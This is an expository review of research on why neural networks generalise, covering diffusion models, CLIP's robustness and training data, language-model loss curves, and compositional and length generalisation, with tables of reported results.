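If convolution were the main reason image generators make new images, networks without it should make different ones. In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025) compared four CIFAR-10 networks, two of them transformers, with the ideal denoiser. All four came close to it at very low and very high noise. At intermediate noise levels, they differed from it by similar amounts and in visibly similar ways.

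The 2026 paper also cites earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that diffusion models with different architectures and training procedures turn the same starting noise into nearly identical pictures. It also discusses a study by Kadkhodaie and colleagues, who found that this holds even for models trained on separate parts of the same data set. Those models have no training images in common, so the agreement must come from something else that the two sets of images share, or from something that the networks share.

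The Wiener filter suggests how this could happen. The Kempner Institute's *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* describes a formula in which the amount of each pattern in the final picture depends on how much of it the starting noise contains and how strongly the data amplify it. Two large samples of similar photographs have nearly the same correlations, so they amplify the same patterns by about the same amounts.

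Consistency across architectures is good evidence that convolution isn't necessary, but weaker evidence that the data are responsible, because comparing the networks can't reveal the effect of something they all share. For example, all of them learned by gradient descent with the same kind of loss, and they may share a simplicity bias. In 2025, Niedoba and colleagues themselves attributed the similarity to an inductive bias that all image denoisers share.

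### When the architecture really imposes the patch

Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, extended Kamb and Ganguli's theory to images whose pixels can take only a few values. Here, noise replaces some pixels with random values. With K possible values and a probability a that a pixel escapes replacement, every pixel on which a training patch disagrees with the noisy one divides the patch's weight by

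1 + aK / (1 − a).

With eight values and a = 0.5, each disagreement makes a patch nine times less likely. As before, the unrestricted optimum copies the training images, and the local, equivariant one produces mosaics.

Bechara and colleagues used networks with a fixed window, which built locality into the architecture. For a convolutional network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with eight values per pixel, the most likely value matched the formula's 92 percent of the time with a three-by-three window, 89 percent with five by five and 82 percent with seven by seven. They attribute the decline to a lack of data. A three-by-three patch has 134 million possible versions and a seven-by-seven patch about 10⁴⁴, while 5,000 images contain only about five million patches of either size. The gap narrowed with more training images.

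In a variant called masked diffusion, noise hides pixels instead of changing them. The local, equivariant optimum is then computed from training patches that match every visible pixel exactly. If there are none, the optimum is undefined, but real networks still produce an output. Even where exact matches existed, the networks behaved more as if near matches counted too, particularly with larger windows. Bechara and colleagues captured this by adding a softness setting, which they had to fit to each trained network. Locality and equivariance were built into these networks but did not fully determine how they generalised. Some further bias, probably towards functions that vary smoothly, must come from the rest of the architecture or from training.

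### What stops the copying

The conclusion that locality "emerges from data statistics" also depends on requiring the denoiser to be linear. The Wiener filter solves the ordinary training problem under that requirement. Without the requirement, the same images and loss lead to the ideal denoiser, whose weights depend on every pixel in the image and which only copies training images. The data alone therefore lead to neither locality nor new images.

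A linear denoiser can't copy its training images because it can't store them individually. It can use only the average image and the covariance matrix, which has about 4.7 million distinct entries, while the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 contain about 154 million numbers.

But restricting a denoiser to linear functions does not make it favour neighbouring pixels. Like a fully connected network, the Wiener filter would work just as well if every image had its pixels scrambled in the same way, so its local shape comes entirely from the images. In this simple case, the two contributions can be separated. The restriction to linear functions makes new pictures possible, and the data determine which pixels the denoiser uses to make them.

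Real diffusion networks aren't linear, so something else must keep them from copying. The architecture alone can't prevent it in most U-Nets. Marion and Wu trained U-Nets on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that they start to reproduce training images if training continues long enough. Larger networks started sooner, and networks with more training images started later. Earlier studies had found that the number of training steps before copying starts grows roughly in proportion to the number of images. Marion and Wu conclude that large models avoid copying mainly because training stops first. Stopping early is part of the inductive bias, but it isn't built-in structure.

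Kamb and Ganguli's explanation is therefore convincing for networks whose architecture computes each output pixel from a small window of the input, such as their ResNet. No amount of training could make such a network the ideal denoiser. For U-Nets and transformers, which can use the whole image, their formula describes part of what the networks do but doesn't explain why they do it.

Lukoianov and colleagues have the better explanation of which pixels such flexible networks use, mainly because of the experiment with the letter W. In the revised summary of their paper, they write that the "primary role" of architectures is to capture locality patterns already in the data. This is reasonable as a claim about locality, but it goes too far as an explanation of new pictures, which also require a limit on how closely the network fits its training set. Architecture also affects picture quality.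 When they removed attention from their U-Net, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images rose from 4.12 to 6.04.

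## Does data explain the robustness of large vision and language models?

Lukoianov and colleagues could add a letter W to every training image because their data set was small and tidy. Models trained on web data are harder to study because nobody knows in advance what the data contains. Much of this research concerns CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million web images and their captions.

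CLIP has two networks, one that turns images into lists of numbers and one that does the same for text. Training uses a contrastive loss, which pulls each image's list towards the list for its own caption and pushes it away from the lists for other captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for every class, and CLIP picks the class whose phrase has the list closest to the photograph's. CLIP can therefore classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels.

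CLIP's results on drawings and paintings looked like a breakthrough. The table gives figures from Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, compares CLIP with ordinary classifiers that use the same kind of image network. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. Renditions are paintings, cartoons and other depictions of ImageNet's objects.

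| Image network | Training | ImageNet photographs | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 76.1% | 35.1% | 22.2% |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 59.9% | 60.5% | 35.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 50.9% | 38.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 66.9% | 77.8% | 48.5% |

CLIP was less accurate than the ordinary classifiers on ImageNet's own photographs but much more accurate on renditions and sketches. On artificial distortions and deliberate attacks, however, it was less accurate than they were, and writing the name of a wrong class on the images lowered its accuracy by about 35 points.

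### Most models fall on one line

Raw accuracy is a poor measure of robustness, because networks that do better on ImageNet usually do better on other test sets too. Taori and colleagues (2020) and Miller and colleagues (2021) plotted many networks' accuracy on ImageNet against their accuracy on a second test set and found that the points lie close to a single line, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line".

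Effective robustness is a model's height above that line. If acc₁ is its accuracy on ImageNet, acc₂ its accuracy on the second test set, and β the function that describes the line, then

effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁).

ImageNetV2 is a second set of photographs that researchers collected by imitating ImageNet's original procedure. Most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 percentage points on it, so one that scores 75 percent on ImageNet should score about 63 percent on ImageNetV2. CLIP models lose only about 6 points, so a CLIP model with the same ImageNet score would score about 69 percent. Its effective robustness would be the 6-point difference between 69 and 63 percent.

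Networks that are more accurate on familiar data have often been more accurate on new data too, but this pattern can fail. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports an experiment on coloured digits in which colour was a less reliable clue in the test than in training. The pattern held when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, the networks that did better on the familiar distribution did worse on the new one.

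### Ruling out language, size and the loss function

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways that could explain its effective robustness. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions, the phrases users write for each class, and the contrastive loss. OpenAI had already found that the architecture and size of the image network made no difference to this robustness.

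They ruled out the number of images as the explanation based on earlier work by Taori, Miller and their colleagues, who had trained networks on random subsets of a data set. This lowered accuracy but left the networks on the same line.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one network on the photographs with this text, as in CLIP, and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Both had roughly the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

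In a second experiment, the researchers kept the varied images but removed most of the language. They trained a network on about 15 million Flickr images without captions, then taught it to classify images using only the 11 percent whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7 percent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 percent on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on the same images with all their captions scored 37.9 and 19.9 percent, so the two had similar effective robustness.

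The remaining two candidates also failed to explain the robustness. Changing the class phrases altered effective robustness only as much as mixing in random guesses would. Networks trained on ImageNet with various contrastive losses showed little or no effective robustness.

By elimination, Fang and colleagues attributed the models' robustness to their training distribution, and specifically to its diversity. Their experiments show that the distribution matters more convincingly than they show that diversity is the reason. ImageNet and the Flickr collection differ in many ways besides diversity, and a web collection may simply contain the kinds of images researchers test on.

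### Removing similar images, then a whole domain

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for near-duplicates of test images in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. About 3 percent of the images in the standard sketch test had near-duplicates there. CLIP correctly classified up to 69 percent of sketches with a near-duplicate in the training data, compared with 35 percent of sketches that had no close match.

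The researchers then went beyond near-duplicates and deleted, for every test sketch, all training images that resembled it more closely than any ImageNet photograph did. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8 percent on sketches, down from 50.2 percent. An ImageNet classifier with the same accuracy on photographs should score about 14 percent, so the model still had an effective robustness of about 31 points.

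Close matches to the test images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. But the method compared images one at a time, so it could remove a sketch of a dog that resembled a test image and leave thousands of sketches of other things. A model trained on the remaining images could still learn what sketches look like. This problem, called domain contamination, occurs when the training data include the kind of example that is supposed to be new in the test.

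To measure its effect, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, set out to remove every rendition. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether the image kept fine texture, and used these labels to train programs to sort about 200 million images. Renditions made up at least 7.9 percent of the collection by a strict standard and 13.9 percent by a looser one, compared with 0.4 and 1.2 percent of ImageNet. They still made up at least 6.4 percent of the set from which the 2023 study had removed close matches to six test sets.

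The strict standard produced LAION-Natural, a set of 57 million images that are almost all photographs. The researchers trained CLIP on it and on other sets of the same size, then tested each model on images they had also checked for the wrong style.

| Training set (57 million images each) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
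| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on them. The second row gives the cleanest comparison, because the random sample also contains many ambiguous images. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. More photographs didn't close the gap. On most rendition tests, the model without renditions reached only about 40 percent of the accuracy of a model trained on a random sample, whether the training sets had 4 million images or 57 million.

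This is strong evidence that CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to sketches and paintings came largely from training on them. Such training doesn't explain all of CLIP's robustness, though. On unusual or difficult photographs, the model trained on LAION-Natural had as much effective robustness as one trained on the full collection. Photographs also helped somewhat with renditions, since the more photographs a training set contained, the fewer renditions the model needed to reach a given accuracy on them.

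### Coverage and diversity

If 8 to 14 percent of web data consists of renditions such as sketches, then sketches are out-of-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet but not for one trained on web data. The web-trained model's high accuracy on sketches would still be an effect of its data, because the data covered the test domain, but it would not be evidence that the data taught the model to generalise beyond it.

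Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by controlling which styles and objects CLIP was trained on. They kept the training sets comparable in size and always tested on sketches of the same classes. The four other styles in the table are clip art, infographics, paintings and very simple line drawings.

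| Training images besides photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Four other styles | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of other classes among the possible answers | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of classes not among the possible answers | 36.9% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Making the training data more diverse without adding sketches raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points. This is generalisation to a new style, though paintings and clip art share features with sketches. Training data that directly covered the tested sketches added another 14.2 points.

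Surprisingly, adding sketches made the model slightly worse in the third row. Kempf and colleagues suspected that it had learned a shortcut, assigning any sketch to one of the classes it had seen as sketches. The fourth row supports this explanation. When the added sketches showed only objects that could not be answers in the test, the shortcut no longer led to wrong answers, and accuracy rose.

Diverse training data also has limits. CLIP failed on the simple line drawings when they were the unseen style, even after training on all the others. Kempf and colleagues found that the network processed these drawings with few of the internal features it used for other styles.

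In their experiments, ordinary classifiers also became more robust as the mixture of styles grew, but CLIP remained more robust on the same mixtures. The training method may therefore matter more than Fang and colleagues' earlier finding about language suggested.

### The same question for language models

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea of a common line to language models. These models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, and their loss is lower when they give the correct token more probability. The researchers measured loss on general text and on the correct answers to test questions for over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training.

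For models with the same training set-up, the two losses followed a curve called a shifted power law:

L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y.

L_x and L_y are a model's losses on two different sets of texts. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models of this kind could reach on each set, and K and κ are numbers that the researchers fitted to the checkpoints. If E_x is 2, E_y is 3, K is 2 and κ is 1, a model with a loss of 3 on the first set has a loss of 5 on the second, and a model with a loss of 2.5 on the first has a loss of 4 on the second.

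The researchers then changed one factor at a time, retrained, and checked whether the new models fell on the old curve. Changing the training text moved the curve a long way, but replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, a state-space model, hardly moved it. Model size, the length of text a model processes at once, and the optimiser's settings had almost no effect, while how text was divided into tokens had a small effect. The next table compares models with about 420 million weights after roughly 8 billion tokens of training.

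| Training text | Architecture | Average loss on general text | Average loss on five question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |

Changing the architecture changed the average loss on the questions by at most 0.16. Changing the training data from C4, a general collection of web pages, to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages, changed that loss by 0.74 for Llama and 0.87 for Mamba, although the average loss on general text stayed almost the same.

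Coverage probably accounts for much of this difference too. At least two thirds of the gap between FineWeb-Edu and C4 comes from one of the five question sets, MMLU, a set of exam questions on academic subjects. Educational web pages are likely to resemble these questions. On two other sets, which test everyday common sense, the models trained on C4 did slightly better. The experiment shows convincingly that training data affect which tasks a model does well on, but it wasn't designed to test models on inputs unlike anything in their training data.

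### What the comparisons leave out

Effective robustness and loss-to-loss curves both measure how well a model does on one dataset given how well it does on another, so they leave out any benefit that improves performance on both. For example, an architecture that learns faster moves further along the same curve and reaches lower losses on both datasets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues accept this, and advise engineers to choose architectures for efficiency.

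*Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) reports that Mamba's loss fell more slowly than a transformer's at first but caught up by 60 billion tokens, while models that combined the two designs reached a lower loss than either. Comparing architectures in small models takes care, because poorly chosen settings can easily make an architecture look worse than it is. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with between 4 million and 268 million weights and found that small ones are very sensitive to settings such as the step size. They could see no regular relationship between size and loss when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, but could estimate it accurately with 256.

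Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *CLIMP*, built a version of CLIP with Mamba in place of transformers and trained it on 12 million captioned images. It averaged 35.2 percent accuracy on five shifted variants of ImageNet, compared with 33.2 percent for the best transformer trained on the same data. But these are raw accuracies, so the model may have been better in general rather than more robust. The two models also used different text networks, each with its own earlier training. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that architecture affects how much accuracy image classifiers lose under gradual changes, even with the same training data and similar numbers of weights.

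A further objection is that the architectures in these comparisons may share the biases that matter. Llama and Mamba both apply the same learned rules at every position in a text, and both learn by gradient descent to predict the next token. If these shared features make generalisation possible, swapping one model for the other can't reveal it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues themselves suggest that current architectures may have very similar inductive biases, and leave open whether another architecture could fit its training text equally well but follow a different curve.

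Architecture seems to affect mathematical reasoning even when the training data is the same. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the same 125 billion tokens. The models' layers contained different numbers of small networks, called experts, of which only a few process any given token. On general knowledge and common sense, a model's error depended almost entirely on its training loss. On school mathematics problems, among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token did better. Adding experts without using more of them per token kept lowering the training loss, but beyond a certain point it worsened performance on the mathematics problems.

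Changes to the learning rate and initial weights produced similar gaps between knowledge and reasoning, so the effect isn't unique to architecture. But it does show that models can learn from the same text, reach the same loss and still differ in what they can do. Lourie and colleagues nonetheless adopted the working assumption in 2026 that models trained on the same data to equal loss have equal capabilities. An earlier survey, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), gives some reason for caution. It re-examined published attempts to predict performance on particular tasks from training loss, and found that a simple linear trend fitted closely in only 39 percent of cases.

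## What makes a network extend a rule to new symbols, new combinations and longer inputs?

A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can apply them to sums it has never seen. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks can't explain how people apply rules to new cases. People who can think one thought can also think others made from the same parts, a property Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". A symbolic program has this property because "loves" is a relation with two slots, and any name that fits one slot fits the other. A network may have it too, but it is just as easy to build one that handles "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John".

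Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that nothing about a network's architecture guarantees that it will be systematic, whereas in people systematicity seems to be no accident. If a network did turn out to be systematic, they thought, it would simply be a way of running a symbolic program. They left open the possibility that training could make a network systematic, and researchers can now test which kinds of training do.

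### New symbols

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks to complete patterns. Each prompt contained three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by the first two tokens of a second example of the same pattern. After "lamp fox lamp, tree cup" the right answer is "tree", and after "lamp fox fox, tree cup" it is "cup". The actual tokens were arbitrary and chosen at random for each prompt, so in the basic version of the task no token indicated which pattern applied.

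A network could solve this by learning facts about particular tokens or by learning which role each token plays. To find out which, Li and Webb averaged the network's internal activity at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and again over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens. Then they gave the network a new ABA prompt, subtracted the ABA average from its activity at that position and added the ABB average. A network that stores the rule separately from the tokens should now answer as if the prompt were ABB. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which this happens.

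The flip rate depended heavily on how varied the training data were.

| What the researchers varied | Less varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |

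The last row concerns role-token bias. With a bias of 100 percent, half the tokens appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B, so a network could succeed by memorising each token's role. Li and Webb then reversed these roles in the test. At 100 percent bias, networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, but networks with a large vocabulary still followed the rule. Presumably, learning one rule is easier than memorising the roles of thousands of tokens.

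A low flip rate can have different causes. Networks trained on very few examples did badly on all new prompts. Networks trained with 100 tokens and two rules answered new prompts correctly, but by some method that the swap didn't affect. The low flip rates were also partly due to when Li and Webb measured them, which was when accuracy first reached 95 percent. When they kept training the networks with small vocabularies long after that, the flip rate rose sharply. Varied data therefore made the networks find the more general solution sooner, but some eventually found it without varied data.

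Changing the architecture made much less difference. Li and Webb altered three features of the transformer that might help with symbols, one at a time. Flip rates stayed at 100 percent for two of the changes and averaged about 90 percent for the third, which replaced the dot product in the relevance scores with a small learned network. A multilayer perceptron, a stack of fully connected layers with no attention, also had a flip rate of 100 percent in all five runs, though it took about 40,000 training steps to reach top accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. On a second task, in which "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" should lead to "tall", both kinds of network again had flip rates of 100 percent.

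Li and Webb conclude that data diversity, not architecture, is the main cause. They make a good case that attention is unnecessary here, but all their networks, including the perceptron, have another useful built-in feature. Each network looks up its tokens in a single table, so "lamp" enters as the same list of numbers wherever it occurs, apart from a positional code. ABA and ABB differ only in which positions hold the same token, and a shared table makes those matches much easier to detect. With a separate table for each position, a network would have to learn, for every token, that its entries in different tables represent the same token.

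The new prompts also used tokens from the training vocabulary, but in new combinations or, in the reversed test, new roles. Within those limits, the results support half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. The same architecture was systematic after some kinds of training but not others, so it didn't guarantee systematicity. But a network with no built-in rule for handling symbols learned something that works like one.

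### Learning from examples in the prompt

Large language models can also learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Architecture seems to matter more for this in-context learning.

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sequences of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence had eight characters with their labels, then a ninth character for the network to label. A character's label never changed during training, so a network could either memorise it or, if the character had already appeared in the sequence, copy it from there. To see which the networks had learned to do, they tested them on characters that were absent from training and had randomly assigned labels, so only the examples in the sequence could help.

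Transformers passed this test only if their training data was bursty, meaning that a character tended to appear several times in one sequence. The data also had to contain many kinds of character, each fairly rare. In-context learning improved as the number of kinds rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800. Text has both properties, since an unusual name may be absent from most documents but appear ten times in one.

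The networks that were best at using the examples were usually worst at remembering labels. To get both abilities in one network, the researchers made some characters much more common than others. They set the probability of the r-th most common character in proportion to

1 / r^α.

With α = 0, all characters are equally common, and the network learned from context but memorised almost nothing. With α = 1, the second most common character appears half as often as the first and the tenth a tenth as often, which is roughly how words are distributed in natural languages. At this setting, the network memorised the common characters and still learned from context.

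These data had no such effect on recurrent networks. Chan and colleagues matched these networks to the transformer in depth and number of weights and tried many settings, but none did better than chance on the new characters.

Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick later found that this result doesn't always hold. Their paper, *Is Attention Required for ICL?* (2023), compared 13 architectures, including several without attention. When they repeated the character experiment, all three kinds of recurrent network learned from context in their best runs, if at least 90 percent of the training sequences were bursty. On average these networks still failed, and Lee and colleagues attribute the successes to lucky settings. RetNet, a newer architecture that can also run as a recurrent network, succeeded in only 2 of 108 runs. No architecture learned from context when none of the sequences were bursty.

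Lee and colleagues also used three simpler tasks that a network can solve only from the prompt, such as recalling which number goes with which letter. All 13 architectures learned the easiest versions. This may explain why architecture made so little difference in Li and Webb's experiments, where the basic task can also be solved only from the prompt. Architecture has more influence on which solution a network finds when the data also allow memorising, as in the character experiment. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because role-token bias also makes memorising possible, and it affected Li and Webb's perceptrons and transformers in much the same way.

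### New combinations

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge into a test called SCAN in 2018. A network translates commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. Recurrent networks got more than 99 percent of new commands right when the researchers held out commands at random. In a harder version, "jump" appeared in training only by itself, while other verbs appeared in all sorts of phrases. The networks could then translate only about 1 percent of commands such as "jump twice". When the test commands needed longer sequences of actions than any in training, the best score was about 21 percent. (Lake and Baroni later got far better results by training a transformer on many related tasks.)

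The same problem exists in vision. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained a convolutional network to name two attributes of an image, such as colour and shape. Three colours and three shapes, for example, make nine combinations. If each colour appears in training with two of the shapes, the network sees six combinations and is tested on the other three. Its accuracy was close to 100 percent on the combinations it had seen, but dropped by 27 to 95 percent on the others. Accuracy on one attribute in each data set barely fell, which suggests that networks rely on whichever attribute is easier to see. Using a vision transformer didn't help.

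Four times as many images of the same combinations didn't solve the problem either, and accuracy still fell by 60 to 80 percent. In this test, each colour appeared with only one shape. If every red object is a square and every blue one a circle, a network can name the shape from the colour alone, and more red squares won't reveal the mistake. The data don't determine which rule is right, just as observed emeralds fit both "green" and "grue" in Goodman's example.

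Training on more combinations did help, but accuracy on unseen ones was high only when few were left out. When training included fewer than a tenth of the combinations, accuracy on new ones was no better than guessing. It was about 60 to 80 percent when training included between a quarter and three quarters of them, and above 90 percent on most data sets when training included more than that.

Uselis and colleagues also examined how the networks represented the images internally. As training became more varied, the list of numbers for a combination came closer to a simple sum:

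u(red, square) = u(red) + u(square).

If this holds exactly, a network can work out new combinations by addition and subtraction. For example, a red circle equals a red square plus a blue circle minus a blue square. The researchers proved that, under some further conditions, seeing each value in two combinations is then enough. With ten colours and ten shapes, a network would need to see only 20 combinations to get the other 80 right. But the networks developed such representations only after seeing most of the combinations, so the theorem shows how useful the structure would be, but not how to get it from little data. CLIP and similar models have this structure to some extent, and they did better than networks trained from scratch, though they were still far from perfect.

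Built-in structure can partly make up for gaps in the training data. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained over 5,000 vision models on images with several labelled attributes. Perceptrons did worst, and modern convolutional networks did best among the ordinary designs. With the amount and variety of training data held constant, the models did better when a test image shared more attributes with the nearest training image. No model could handle attribute values that were missing from training.

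A design with a separate network for each attribute did better still, beating the best ordinary design by an average of 21 points. A network that names only shapes needs to learn about colour only where it helps identify shape. But using separate networks makes the model several times larger, so Camposampiero and colleagues designed Attribute Invariant Networks, which give each attribute its own first layer and share the remaining layers. The table shows how often three designs named every attribute correctly in new combinations.

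| Images | Ordinary network (ResNet-18) | Attribute Invariant Network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on a robot arm (MPI3D) | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| Puzzle figures (I-RAVEN) | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Cars (Cars3D) | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| Simple solid objects (CLEVR) | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |
| Extra weights | none | 6 to 16% | 300 to 600% |

The training data were the same for all three designs, so the improvement came from the architecture. The improvement also depended on knowledge from outside the images, because an engineer had to decide in advance which attributes to separate. Those attributes are known for a labelled collection of cars but not for photographs from the web.

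Camposampiero and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet generally did worse than models trained from scratch, while Uselis and colleagues found that pretraining always helped. One difference is that Camposampiero and colleagues continued to adjust all the weights, whereas Uselis and colleagues kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained only a small classifier on top. Further training on few combinations may damage useful pretrained representations.

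### Right answers from the wrong features

High accuracy on new combinations doesn't prove that a network has learned the parts and the rule for combining them. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, tested this with small coloured grids modelled on ARC, a set of visual puzzles. Each grid contains one object, and the network must redraw it after an action, such as a move six pixels up or left. Two shapes, two colours and two actions make eight combinations, and the training data included four: red squares, blue squares and red crosses moving up, and red squares moving left.

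The hardest test was a blue cross moving left. A perceptron, a convolutional network, a transformer and a model designed to pick out objects all got every picture wrong, but a network that the researchers designed for the purpose made no mistakes. It could only copy whole rows and columns of pixels from one place to another, which is a good way to shift an object of any shape or colour.

The researchers then replaced the two moves with rotations of 90 and 180 degrees. As they expected, the same network failed the corresponding test. Its copying layer also showed that it had been rearranging lines of the grid rather than treating the object as a unit. The engineers had supplied the solution for moves, although the network's perfect score alone might have suggested that it had learned about objects and actions.

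Dimitriadis and Samothrakis take this as evidence that ordinary networks don't learn reusable parts on their own. The tests can't establish that in general, because the training data contained very few shapes, colours and actions. Judging by the other studies, networks fail to separate attributes under these conditions. The row-and-column method was also a correct rule for moving things. It was wrong only as a general account of objects, which no single accuracy test could have revealed.

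### Longer inputs and positional information

Networks often fail on inputs longer than those in training, partly because of how they encode each token's position. If a transformer learns a separate code for each position and trains on inputs of up to 50 tokens, the code for position 51 keeps its random initial values. Llama models use a rotary code, which makes relevance scores depend on the distance between two tokens. This avoids untrained codes, but a distance of 400 is still new to a network trained only on distances up to 49. A third option is to omit the code and rely on the restriction that each position can draw only on earlier ones.

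Lee and colleagues trained networks on prompts with up to 31 solved examples and tested them on prompts with many more. Transformers with learned or rotary positional codes got worse beyond the trained length, even though extra examples should have made the task easier. Recurrent networks declined less. On the recall task, the best transformers at every length had either no positional code or a fixed one made of sine waves. Transformers without a code also did better on longer prompts when the task was to predict a number from examples, but they still got worse as the prompts grew.

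Some tasks need positional information, and no single positional code is best for every task. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) proves that, under idealised training, a transformer without a positional code will eventually generalise to longer inputs if the solution never refers to particular distances, such as "the token just before this one". If the solution does need such distances, the guarantee applies only to transformers with a code for each position.

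### Memory

A network also needs the right kind of memory for longer inputs. To tell whether a string of a's and b's contains an even number of b's, it only has to store whether the count so far is even or odd, however long the string is. To reverse the string, it has to store every letter. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, such strings of 20 letters, and a memory with a fixed number of states will be too small beyond some length. A stack solves this problem by storing each letter on top of the last and then returning them from the top down.

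The Chomsky hierarchy classifies tasks by the kind of memory they need. Regular tasks need a fixed number of states, context-free tasks need a stack, and context-sensitive tasks need a tape that can be read and written at any point. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) tested whether this classification predicts what networks can do. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks and tested them on longer inputs, counting only the best of ten runs for each setting.

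Delétang and colleagues found that simple recurrent networks and transformers failed to generalise on tasks above the regular level of the Chomsky hierarchy. LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with a more controlled memory, also managed tasks that need only counting. Only networks with a stack or tape that they could learn to use generalised on harder tasks. Some of the networks that failed had fitted their training data perfectly, and more data and training did not help them. This is one of the clearest cases in which architecture determines whether a network generalises. The transformers' failures can't be due to one bad choice of positional encoding, because the researchers tried five options, including none.

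### Which rules transformers can extend

The Chomsky hierarchy doesn't fit transformers well. They fail on some tasks in its simplest class, the regular languages, such as deciding whether a count is even, yet succeed on some tasks that no finite-state machine can solve. Researchers have therefore looked for a way to classify tasks based on what a transformer's layers compute.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduced RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. It conjectured that transformers tend to extend a task to longer inputs if a RASP-L program can solve the task at every length. Such tasks include counting, sorting, finding the most common token and copying a string in which no token repeats. To copy "k f q", a network that has just written "f" can look for "f" in the original and write whatever follows it. This method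 fails when the string contains several f's, and transformers do have trouble extending general copying to longer strings. They also have trouble with addition and parity (whether a count is even).

The conjecture also implied that hard tasks could be made easier by changing how the problems are written. With changes such as adding markers to show which digits belong together, transformers extended addition and parity well beyond the lengths they were trained on. The architecture was the same, but the new format allowed a simple program to solve the tasks.

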